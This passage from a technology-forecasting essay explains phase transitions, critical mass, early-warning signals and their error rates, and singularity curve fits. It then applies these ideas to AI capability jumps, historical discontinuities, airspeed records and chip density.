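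Very pure water in small drops can remain liquid down to about −40 °C. Freezing requires a seed, a crystal large enough to keep growing. Forming a crystal's surface takes energy in proportion to its area, while freezing its interior releases energy in proportion to its volume. Small crystals have a lot of surface for their volume, so they melt again. The smallest crystal that can grow has a radius of roughly 50 nanometres at −1 °C and 5 nanometres at −10 °C. At −1 °C such a crystal almost never forms by chance, but a speck of dust can provide a surface on which one forms more easily, and adding ice starts the freezing at once.

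Forecasters therefore have to estimate separately when a transition becomes possible and when it happens. The first depends on the control parameter and may be predictable. The second depends on when a seed appears, so the best available forecast may be a probability per year.

Restoring the old conditions may not restore the old phase. In the table's example, a system that has become ordered at T − T₀ = 0.5 stays ordered when it warms past 1, because it is then in the other valley, which disappears only at T − T₀ = 1.33. Between 0 and 1.33, the system's state therefore depends on its history as well as its temperature, which physicists call hysteresis. The delay can also be much longer in one direction. For example, water can stay liquid far below 0 °C, but ice melts from its surface at almost exactly 0 °C.

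### Finite systems

Strictly speaking, no real system has a phase transition. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains that the sharp jumps and infinities occur only in systems with infinitely many parts. Physicists calculate a material's behaviour by adding up a smooth function for each state it could be in, and a finite sum of smooth functions is smooth. A finite magnet therefore changes steeply but continuously.

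The steepness of the transition depends on the number of parts in the system. Suppose one phase has a free energy per part that is lower by a thousandth of k_BT, the typical thermal energy. With 100 parts, the system is 1.1 times as likely to be in that phase as in the other. With 1,000 parts it is 2.7 times as likely, and with 10,000 parts 22,000 times. A litre of water has more than 10²⁵ molecules, so the smoothing of its transitions is too slight to notice.

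The response at a critical point stays finite for the same reason. In Landau's averaged equation, the peak response grows as the square root of the number of parts, so a system a hundred times larger has a peak only ten times higher. An industry of thirty companies would have a low, broad peak that is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

### Critical mass and lock-in

Some products, such as telephones, become more valuable to each user as others join. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, analysed such products and found that the same price is usually compatible with several different numbers of users. The number a service reaches depends partly on how many users it starts with.

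A simple model of a messaging service behaves much like Landau's first-order equation. Suppose that if everyone joined, the service would be worth between $0 and $100 a month to each person, with these values spread evenly. Its actual value to each person is proportional to the fraction of people who have joined. When a fraction n has joined, starting with those who value it most, the last person to join values it at 100n(1 − n) dollars a month. More people join if this is above the price, and people leave if it is below.

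| Monthly price | Share of people needed before the service grows | Share at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | it never grows | – |
| $25 | 50% | 50% |
| $21 | 30% | 70% |
| $16 | 20% | 80% |
| $9 | 10% | 90% |

The price is the control parameter, and the share of the population using the service is the order parameter. With no users at all, the service is worthless to the first person to join, so cutting the price from $30 to $9 attracts nobody, and a forecaster plotting users against price would see a flat line. But if a promotion brings in 15% of the population at $9, usage grows to 90% without further promotion. The company can then raise the price to almost $25 before the network collapses. At $16, 80% of the population or nobody might use the service, depending on its history.

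Economides and Himmelberg's *Critical Mass and Network Size with Application to the US Fax Market* (1995) likewise finds a range of prices with three possible outcomes. In the example above, these are no users, the share needed for growth (an unstable balance, like the top of Landau's hill), and the share at which growth stops. Their earlier paper, *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (1994), defines critical mass as the smallest network that can sustain itself in equilibrium, which is 50% in the example (the row for $25). Many people use the phrase for the share needed before growth starts, which is often much smaller, so a forecaster should check which meaning an estimate uses.

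Starting is easier in practice than in the example, where users care equally about reaching everyone. Real users mostly want to reach people they know, so a small group can pass its own critical mass and act as a seed. Facebook, for instance, opened in 2004 to students at a single university.

### When adoption stays smooth

Some products spread from person to person without a sudden jump in adoption. Michard and Bouchaud's *Theory of collective opinion shifts* models people who each decide whether to buy something based on their own taste, a shared influence such as the price, and what everyone else is doing. Suppose that each purchase leads, through imitation, to an average of s further purchases. A price cut that would attract one new buyer without imitation then attracts 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s) buyers. The total is 2 if s is 0.5 and 10 if s is 0.9, and adoption jumps if s reaches 1.

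People with similar tastes are more likely to be close to buying at the same time, so a uniform population has a higher s than a diverse one. Below the threshold, imitation makes adoption steeper but leaves it continuous and reversible.

Michard and Bouchaud compared the model with the number of mobile phones in five European countries between 1994 and 2003. The number rose about 20-fold or more, and growth was fastest in early 2000 in all five. The curves were steep, especially in Germany, but they all seemed to lie in the smooth regime. Steepness varied across countries roughly as the model predicts for strong imitation, though five countries are too few to test this well. Even stronger imitation could not have produced a true jump, because phone companies could sell only a limited number of phones a month.

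Recordings of applause show real jumps. An audience of about 1,000 took more than ten seconds to stop clapping after some performances, but only about a second after others. Clapping doesn't depend on manufacturing, so only the time people take to hear one another delays the change.

### The connection of a random network

A network can also have a second-order transition. Suppose that a company sells radios that relay one another's messages, and that links form between random pairs of radios. Let c be the average number of links per radio. A radio reaches c others directly, about c² through one relay, c³ through two, and so on. When c is below 1, the total including itself is

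1 + c + c² + c³ + … = 1/(1 − c)

This total becomes infinite at c = 1. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 what happens there: a single cluster forms that contains a sizeable share of the whole network. Call that share S. A radio is outside the large cluster only if none of its links leads into it. It has cS such links on average, and because the links are random, the chance of having none is e^(−cS). Therefore

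S = 1 − e^(−cS)

| Average links per radio | Radios that a typical radio can reach | Share in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | almost none |
| 0.9 | 10 | almost none |
| 0.99 | 100 | almost none |
| 1.1 | – | 18% |
| 1.5 | – | 58% |
| 2 | – | 80% |

In a network of a million radios, raising c, the average number of links per radio, from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the number of links by 22% and creates a connected cluster of about 176,000 radios. This would seem sudden to users, but the transition is second-order because S, the fraction of radios in the largest cluster, grows continuously from zero. There is also a warning sign before the transition, since the average number of radios that one radio can reach grows tenfold between c = 0.9 and c = 0.99.

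The formula for the first phase does not apply in the second. At c = 1.5 it gives a reach of −2 radios, much as a hyperbolic equation gives a negative quantity after its singularity. At c = 1 the reach stays finite because the network is finite. In a network of a million radios, the largest cluster at that point has on the order of 10,000 radios, or 1%.

The threshold of one link per radio applies only when links are random. Real radios connect to others nearby, so many of their links lead back to the same neighbours. If the radios are scattered at random over a flat area and each connects to every other within a fixed range, the threshold is about 4.5 links per radio.

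### Phase transitions in small neural networks

*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) derives transitions of both kinds for small linear neural networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The control parameter is γ, the strength of a penalty on large weights, which engineers use to keep a network simple. The order parameter, m, measures the size of the weights. When m is zero, the network's output does not depend on its input, and the network has learned nothing.

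In a simplified version of their argument, all the weights have the same size m. Setting most of the constants to 1 and writing s for how strongly the inputs predict the right answer, the quantity that training minimises is:

| Layers between input and output | Quantity minimised | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m² − sm + γm² | none |
| 1 | m⁴ − sm² + γm² | second-order |
| 2 | m⁶ − sm³ + γm² | first-order |

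The middle row is Landau's second-order equation, with γ − s in place of a(T − T_c). The network learns only if s is larger than γ. In the last row, the γm² term is largest when m is small, so there is always a valley at m = 0, and the network has to get over a hill before it starts to learn.

Ziyin and Ueda checked this by training networks. As they raised the penalty, the weights shrank continuously to zero in networks with one middle layer, but dropped abruptly to zero in those with two. When they started training a deeper network with weights close to zero and added random noise, its error rose slightly and later fell steeply, as it would if the network had crossed a hill. They found the same transitions in nonlinear networks.

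*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows that a linear network can go through several transitions, learning one feature of the data after another as the penalty on the network weakens and passes each feature's threshold. These transitions too are second-order with one middle layer and first-order with more. If a large AI model learns thousands of features in this way, the small jumps might add up to a smooth curve.

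*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a model closer to the networks behind chatbots, a single attention layer, which is the component that determines which earlier words a language model uses. The layer was trained to copy the preceding symbol in a sequence, one step in how language models pick up patterns from a prompt. The control parameter was the number of training sequences. With softmax attention, the standard kind, networks trained on fewer than about 300 sequences attended almost equally to every symbol, while those trained on more attended mainly to the preceding one. With linear attention, a simplified kind, the network started to use its input at a second-order transition and then shifted gradually towards copying.

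Lavie and colleagues' theory predicts the threshold at which copying starts. The threshold grows roughly as L(ln L)² for sequences of length L, and the prediction matched their experiments for a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. They also conclude that the start of copying is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities, because the first-order transition gives no precursor. This is true for someone who watches only the network's performance, but someone who knows the governing equation can predict the jump.

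Nobody has such an equation for a large language model. These results also concern separate networks trained with different amounts of data or different penalties, not one technology improving from year to year. They show that abrupt gains in ability can be real, but not how common such gains are in large models.

### When the term is more than a metaphor

For a technology, the term "phase transition" has a definite meaning only if the parts of the system affect one another, though people often use it for any rapid change. Suppose that solar panels become cheaper than power from the grid and most homeowners buy them within a few years. If each homeowner decides independently, adoption follows from how costs and preferences vary among them. It can rise very steeply, but it would reverse if the price did, and it doesn't depend on reaching a critical mass.

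The forecaster also needs a measurable order parameter, a measurable control parameter, and a reason to expect a threshold at a particular value of the control parameter. The date is not a control parameter, because a transition that depends on price will never happen if the price stops falling just above the threshold. An infinity in a fitted equation is not a sufficient reason to expect a threshold, since it may come from neglecting a term, as in the Prandtl–Glauert rule.

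A real transition should be sharper in large systems than in small ones, other things being equal. If it is first-order, there should be places with the same prices and technology but very different levels of adoption, and adoption should persist even after conditions return to what they were. If it is second-order, small changes in conditions should have increasingly large effects as the system approaches the threshold.

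Sparse data can hide whether a transition is first-order or second-order. Aberystwyth University's *Order of phase transitions* notes that this can happen even in the laboratory, when measurements are made at widely spaced temperatures. Most technology data have one point per year, so a jump and a steep but continuous rise can look the same.

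## Testing for a nearby threshold

A system can be close to a threshold while its trend still looks smooth, so forecasters have looked for signs outside the trend. Some watch how the system responds to small shocks, and others fit a curve that becomes infinite at the transition and use it to estimate when the transition will occur. Both methods mislead often enough that forecasters should know their error rates before using them.

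### Slower recovery from shocks

A stable system returns to its usual state after a small shock. In Landau's terms, that state is the bottom of a valley whose slopes push the system back. As the system nears some thresholds, the valley flattens and the push weakens, so recovery takes longer. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that this slowing often starts far from the threshold, which makes it useful as a warning.

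The messaging service described earlier would recover more slowly from a loss of users as its price approached the threshold. Suppose people join or leave at a rate proportional to the gap between the price and what the service is worth to the last person to join. If an outage drives away a few users, they take four times as long to return at a price of $24 a month as at $9. At $25, the highest price at which the network can survive, they do not return at all.

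Forecasters can rarely shock a system on purpose, but most systems receive small shocks all the time. Let y be the system's distance from its usual state, and suppose a random shock arrives in every period. Then

y(next) = ay + shock, with a = e^(−λ)

where λ is the recovery rate per period. The number a is the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the variance of y is 1/(1 − a²):

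| Recovery rate λ | Periods to recover halfway | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 0 | never | 1 | infinite |

Near a threshold, the effects of old shocks linger and new ones add to them, so autocorrelation and variance both rise. Scheffer and colleagues report that autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt climate changes examined in one analysis, and that the variance of the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure.

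A growing technology has no fixed baseline, so a forecaster has to measure departures from its trend. These departures have to be percentages, because absolute departures would probably get larger simply as the technology grows.

### False alarms

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured the error rates of early warning tests. They used three records: a simulated population under increasing stress, a laboratory population of water fleas driven towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice core covering the approach to a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a threshold. They then ran each model 500 times and checked how well a rising variance distinguished the stable runs from those nearing a threshold.

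The next table shows the share of approaching transitions that each method caught when the alarm was strict enough to go off in only 5% of stable systems:

| Record | Number of measurements | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

On both real records, rising variance did no better than an alarm that went off at random, which would also catch 5% of transitions. To catch 90%, rising variance had to raise false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of stable systems. Comparing the models worked better, but the test gave this method an advantage because every simulated system followed one of the two models.

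Other data give better results. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* combined several indicators for collapsing populations. A sensitive alarm produced more than 50% false positives, while a stricter one produced about 10% and still detected up to 65% of collapses.

Historical examples make the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in constant conditions, with no threshold approaching, and selected 266 that had collapsed by chance. These were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation than populations chosen at random, because a chance collapse involves a run of bad luck that looks like slow recovery. Someone who looks for warning signals only before famous technological upheavals introduces the same bias. A fair test must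 also include similar technologies that had no upheaval.

*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show warning signals, even when no threshold is near. Recovery can also slow near a threshold where the system changes steeply but without a jump, so a forecaster cannot tell from even a correct warning whether to expect a jump or a steep, continuous change.

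### Jumps without a warning

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) point out in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that slowing down is a property of second-order transitions, whereas ecological collapses are more like first-order ones. First-order transitions give little warning because a shock or a seed can set one off while the system still recovers almost as fast as before.

A large outside shock can also cause a jump without the system first approaching a threshold, and conditions can change faster than the system can respond. Clements and Ozgul (2016) note in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* that in non-biological systems the strength of the warning signals depends partly on how fast the transition happens.

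A system can approach a threshold slowly and still give no warning signal. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) show this for fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. The slowdown in recovery may affect a combination of quantities that the forecaster's measurements barely reflect. In other models, the valley around the stable state gets narrower instead of flatter, so recovery speeds up and variance falls as the threshold approaches. The absence of a signal is therefore weak evidence that no threshold is near.

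### Dating a transition with a power law

Near a critical temperature, a magnet's response to a weak field grows as a power of the distance to that temperature. Some forecasters put the date in place of the temperature and fit

Q = C(t_c − t)^(−γ)

where Q is the growing quantity, C and γ (gamma) are constants, and t_c is the date of the transition. The 1960 population equation has this form, with γ = 0.99.

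On this view, a technological singularity is a critical point whose date can be read from the curve. But computing power, published papers, stored data and lines of code are all plausible measures of technology to use as Q, and anyone who tests enough of them on short records will find one that follows a power law by chance. Even a real power law can stop holding before the predicted date, as the one for population did.

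The best-known attempt is Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). They fitted world population from the year 0 to 1998, and US share prices over one or two centuries. Some of their curves added oscillations that get faster as t_c approaches:

| Data | Curve | Fitted t_c |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Power law | 2078 |
| World population | With oscillations, best fit | 2056 |
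| World population | With oscillations, second solution | 2079 |
| S&P share index | Power law | 2067 |
| Dow Jones share index | Power law | 2068 |
| Dow Jones share index | With oscillations | 2053 |

Their headline date was 2052, plus or minus 10 years. The margin reflects how far the date moved when they added or dropped a few population figures. It leaves out the version that ended in 1970, which disagreed with the others. Two of their three population fits gave dates outside that range. They acknowledged that the simple power-law fits did not locate t_c reliably.

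The Dow Jones curve predicted 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, with a warning to be very skeptical. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They argued that growth has to level off somewhat before t_c because no real system reaches infinity, and they took the slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun. This makes their idea hard to refute, because almost any population record would support it if both acceleration and a slowdown 80 years before t_c count as evidence for a critical point.

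### Why the date is so uncertain

A later t_c with a larger γ gives nearly the same curve as an earlier t_c with a smaller one. Here are three curves that all double in the first five years:

| Year | t_c in year 10, γ = 1 | t_c in year 20, γ = 2.4 | Exponential, no t_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

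The curves differ by at most about 6% during those five years. With measurement errors of 10%, a forecaster could not distinguish between a singularity in year 10, one in year 20, and none. Knowing γ from a governing equation would help a great deal, but a forecaster who had that equation would have little need to fit the data.

Pedersen's half-joking *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* shows that a fitted singularity date can also be an artifact of the range of dates searched. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress. For four of them, including test scores and the price of using a model, the fit kept improving as the singularity was moved later, so the best-fit date was the latest one the search allowed. Only the fifth, the number of papers about "emergent" AI behavior, had a best-fit date within the range, in 2034. Pedersen concluded that it was human attention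 that was growing hyperbolically. Anyone fitting a t_c can check for this artifact by widening the range of dates and seeing whether t_c moves.

### A proposed fit to AI time horizons

In 2026 Runchey proposed in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* that forecasters fit Sornette's model to METR's time horizon. With h for the horizon, the formula is

ln h = A + B(t_c − t)^m + D(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

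With m = 1 and no oscillations, the formula reduces to METR's exponential, and t_c has no effect on the shape of the curve. With m between 0 and 1 and B negative, growth speeds up until t_c, when the growth rate is infinite but the horizon is still finite, at e^A. The formula therefore does not support Runchey's description of t_c as the date when the horizon stops being a finite number.

Runchey proposes the model mainly because a forecaster can state beforehand how it could fail. An m outside the range from 0 to 1 would count against an approaching transition, and so would a lack of oscillations. In financial crashes, ω (omega) is usually between 6 and 8, which makes each cycle 35 to 46% as long as the one before. The model could also fail if t_c passes without any change. That test is only as strong as the forecaster's definition of a change, and people have already refitted the population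 singularity to later dates.

Runchey did not run the fit, because the record is too short to estimate seven parameters. The 15 leading models that Ge and colleagues used would provide about two data points per parameter. If t_c were in early 2029 and ω were 7, the record from 2019 to the end of 2026 would contain fewer than two cycles, and noise could easily produce a similar pattern by chance.

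The model also assumes that the cause of the transition is already at work. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) considers a case where the cause appears later. Human engineers improve AI by 59% a year until it matches them, and AI then takes over the engineering. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level, the exponential phase lasts ten years and the singularity comes 2.2 years later. No fit to data from the first ten years could reveal the coming singularity. Kendiukhov expects a real handover to be gradual, in which case the line on a logarithmic chart would start to bend upwards beforehand.

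### How often technologies jump

Past technologies provide a starting estimate that does not depend on any theory of the transition. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier rate it puts progress. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large.

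It examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps, which came from 63 events. Many of the earlier trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke with a well-established trend. These are five of them:

| Event | Measure | Change | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive relative to the same weight of TNT | About 2 to 4,500 | About 7,000 |
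| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | Over a week to a few hours | 2,085 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 290 to 10,000 knots | About 500 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About fourfold | 351 |
| A copper-based ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | About 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

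*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), from AI Impacts, puts the average rate of jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it had looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* took a wider sample of 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. It guessed that about 4 of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

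These rates are weak evidence about fast exponentials, because jumps are measured in years of earlier progress. If a measure grows by 1% a year, a tenfold improvement equals about 230 years of progress, but if it doubles every two years, the same improvement equals less than 7 years, which is too few to count as a jump. A technology that doubles this fast would have to improve by a factor of about a million billion at once to make a 100-year jump. The absence of jumps in chess programs between 1984 and 2018 is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

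The number of years a jump represents also depends on the curve used to measure it. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of around 400 years if ship size was growing exponentially. But the size of British warships had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve the jump was only 11 or 13 years. Ships could not keep following that curve, and by many measures nobody built a larger one than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

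Some jumps were predictable. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so to cross the Atlantic it must start that phase at about 7,000 knots or more, far above the speed of any aircraft in the 1950s. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have foreseen that the transatlantic speed record would leap as soon as one had the range. Aeroplanes had also been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could set the record until it could carry enough fuel for the crossing. A forecaster can look for a rival technology that is improving quickly but does not yet meet some minimum requirement.

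### Sudden abilities in language models

A jump can also come from the way people score a technology. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance while larger ones did much better. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The paper calls such abilities emergent and argues that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from small models.

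Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and each step up in model size halves the chance of getting any one digit wrong:

| Step | Digits right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.6% |
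| 2 | 8 | 11% |
| 3 | 9 | 35% |
| 4 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 9.75 | 78% |

Giving credit only for perfect answers shows almost no improvement for two steps and then a steep rise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which was all-or-nothing in this way. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that on some tasks the models' underlying predictions improved before their scores did.

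Later work has found sudden changes that scoring does not explain. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small networks of each size that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks the networks either succeeded or failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded changed gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a jump at a size that depended on luck. Lavie and colleagues (2026) found a real first-order jump in attention layers, visible inside the network as well as in its answers. Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the examples from 2022, but their argument does not rule out real jumps.

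A forecaster can test a suspected jump by giving partial credit, adding enough questions to detect very low scores, and training several models of each size. A jump that disappears under these tests may still matter in practice. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so a forecast for accounting should predict the last column of the table.

### What a positive result justifies

How much an early-warning signal should change a forecast depends on its error rates. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that a threshold is near. If an alarm that detects 25% of approaching transitions and has a 5% false-alarm rate goes off, the chance rises to 21%. If it does not go off, the chance falls only to 4%. With the error rates for the ice core, an alarm would leave the chance at about 5%. A warning from the first alarm would justify measuring more often and preparing cheap precautions,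 but not announcing a date.

Even a good power-law fit cannot show whether its equation will fail because of a transition, a slowdown or a fault in the measure. The predicted date is worth discussing only if there is a clear peak at a finite t_c that remains when the forecaster drops some data and lets γ vary.

A jump that appears under several different measures is a reason to re-estimate the growth rate. Grace found sharp changes in growth in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that forecasters should not assume the old rate will resume after a jump.

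## Whether a new technology will extend the trend

The superconductors behind the 1987 jump were ceramics, while nearly all the earlier record holders were metals. A new method can cause a jump like that, or it can keep a trend going by taking over when the old method reaches its ceiling. A forecaster who finds a ceiling therefore has to work out whether it applies to the whole trend or only to the present method.

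### Chains of S-curves

Suppose that each method follows an S-curve, that a new method takes over every T years, and that each has a ceiling c times as high as the last. Performance then rises by a factor of c every T years, so its average doubling time is T/log₂c years. For example, if ceilings rise tenfold and a new method takes over every nine years, performance doubles every 2.7 years on average. On a logarithmic chart, performance rises in steps, but a straight line fits it well over many steps.

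The trend continues only if successors keep taking over at the same intervals and keep raising the performance ceiling by as large a factor. If takeovers start to come every 18 years, the doubling time rises to 5.4 years. If each new ceiling is only twice the last, the doubling time rises to nine years. The successor also has to start close enough to the incumbent's performance. A method that starts at a thousandth of that level needs ten doublings to catch up, and if the incumbent has already reached its ceiling, the best available performance doesn't improve until then.

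### The theorem for multiplied S-curves

Technologies can also work together instead of replacing one another. A faster aircraft may need both a better engine and a better wing, for example, and each makes the other more useful. Ge and colleagues, who made the failed S-curve forecast of AI time horizons, also proved a theorem about this case. They multiply k S-curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

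Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The midpoints of the curves are α apart, and α is at least 2. The theorem describes three periods:

- Up to x = 0, f grows in proportion to e^(kx), to within a factor of 5.
- From then until the last midpoint, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- After the last midpoint, f lies between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

Growth therefore continues until the last inflection point, but it slows along the way. Each curve's percentage growth rate is 1 − σ, the share of its ceiling it has yet to reach. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the growth rate of f is the sum of these shares. This sum starts near k, falls by about one each time a component levels off, and ends at zero.

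For example, a technology's performance might be the product of three components that each double every two years at first and reach their midpoints in years 10, 20 and 30. Performance doubles about every eight months while all three are growing, every year when two are still growing, and every two years when only one is.

The theorem assumes that every component is growing from the start. A new invention more often improves something that already works. In their two-part model of AI, Ge and colleagues treat reasoning in this way, as a factor of 1 + γσ, which has almost no effect until the new component gets going. The last column below uses the same three midpoints, but each component multiplies performance by 1 + 31σ, so its effect rises from nothing to 32-fold:

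| Period | Three S-curves multiplied | Three components that each add a factor of up to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Years 5 to 15 | 4,900-fold growth | 27-fold growth |
| Years 15 to 25 | 180-fold | 27-fold |
| Years 25 to 35 | 6.7-fold | 5.7-fold |

In the middle column, a forecaster can see the slowdown long before the end. In the last column, growth is steady for 20 years, doubling every 2.1 years, and then stops abruptly because there is no fourth component. The record up to year 25 gives almost no sign of this, so the forecaster has to know whether engineers are already working on a fourth component.

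### The airspeed record

The official speed record for aircraft passed through several kinds of engine before it stopped. These are some of the records:

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston and propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston and propeller | 204 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston and propeller | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston and propeller | 755 |
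| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet working partly as a ramjet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet working partly as a ramjet | 3,530 |

From 1913 to 1939, the airspeed record doubled every 13.5 years. The speed of sound then limited what propellers could do. A propeller's tips move through the air faster than the aircraft because they also spin, so shock waves form there first and waste engine power. In 2017, a modified P-51 fighter with a piston engine reached 855 km/h, only 13% faster than the Me 209 flew in 1939.

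The jet engine met all the conditions for a successor. The first jet aircraft flew in August 1939, four months after the Me 209 set its speed record. It was a little slower than the Me 209, but jets had a far higher potential top speed. A German rocket aircraft secretly reached 1,004 km/h in 1941. Between 1945 and 1965 the official record doubled every 11 years, a faster rate than propeller aircraft had achieved since 1913.

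Jets also have a speed limit, set largely by heat. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop warms to T(1 + 0.2M²), where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number. At high altitude, where the air is about −56 °C, this gives 118 °C at Mach 2, 388 °C at Mach 3.2 and about 1,000 °C at Mach 5. Concorde, which cruised at about Mach 2, could use aluminium, but the faster SR-71 needed titanium, and its engines had to take in air that was already extremely hot.

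Engineers had faster methods. The piloted X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004 with a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air. But both launched from under a bomber's wing, and the X-43A's engine ran for only about ten seconds. Nobody turned either into an aircraft that could take off from a runway and break the SR-71's record.

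There were few customers for a faster aircraft. Missiles could deliver warheads faster than any bomber, and satellites could photograph the ground without risking a pilot. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Astral Codex Ten argues that an engineer could have estimated where the last engines would reach their limit, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next kind of engine. A forecaster who extended the jet-age trend from 1965 would have expected a speed record of 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, by 1999.

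Someone who asked only how fast people could fly would have reached a different conclusion, because the Space Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere at about 28,000 km/h in 1981 with a pilot at the controls. More technologies could extend a trend in a broad measure than in a narrow one, so the forecaster has to decide in advance which methods count.

### Waves in chip density

Chip makers have found successor technologies many times. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) tracks transistors per square millimetre in the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel sold each year from 1959 to 2013, and describes the record as six logistic waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

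The waves lasted nine years on average, and tenfold growth every nine years means a doubling time of 2.7 years. This agrees with Burg and Ausubel's figure of 33 months, from a plain exponential fitted to the data since 1973. They link the first wave to the planar transistor, made by printing patterns on flat silicon, and the third to transistors with silicon gates. The sixth may reflect the use of deep-ultraviolet light to print finer patterns. The sixth wave's ceiling was about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 18 for the first.

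Six waves need many more parameters than an exponential, so Burg and Ausubel compared the models on a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The exponential with one change of rate scored −26, two waves −40 and six waves −46. This is good evidence that progress was uneven, but not that it came from six separate technologies, because companies release chips in generations. The best product on sale would therefore improve in steps even if the research behind it advanced smoothly.

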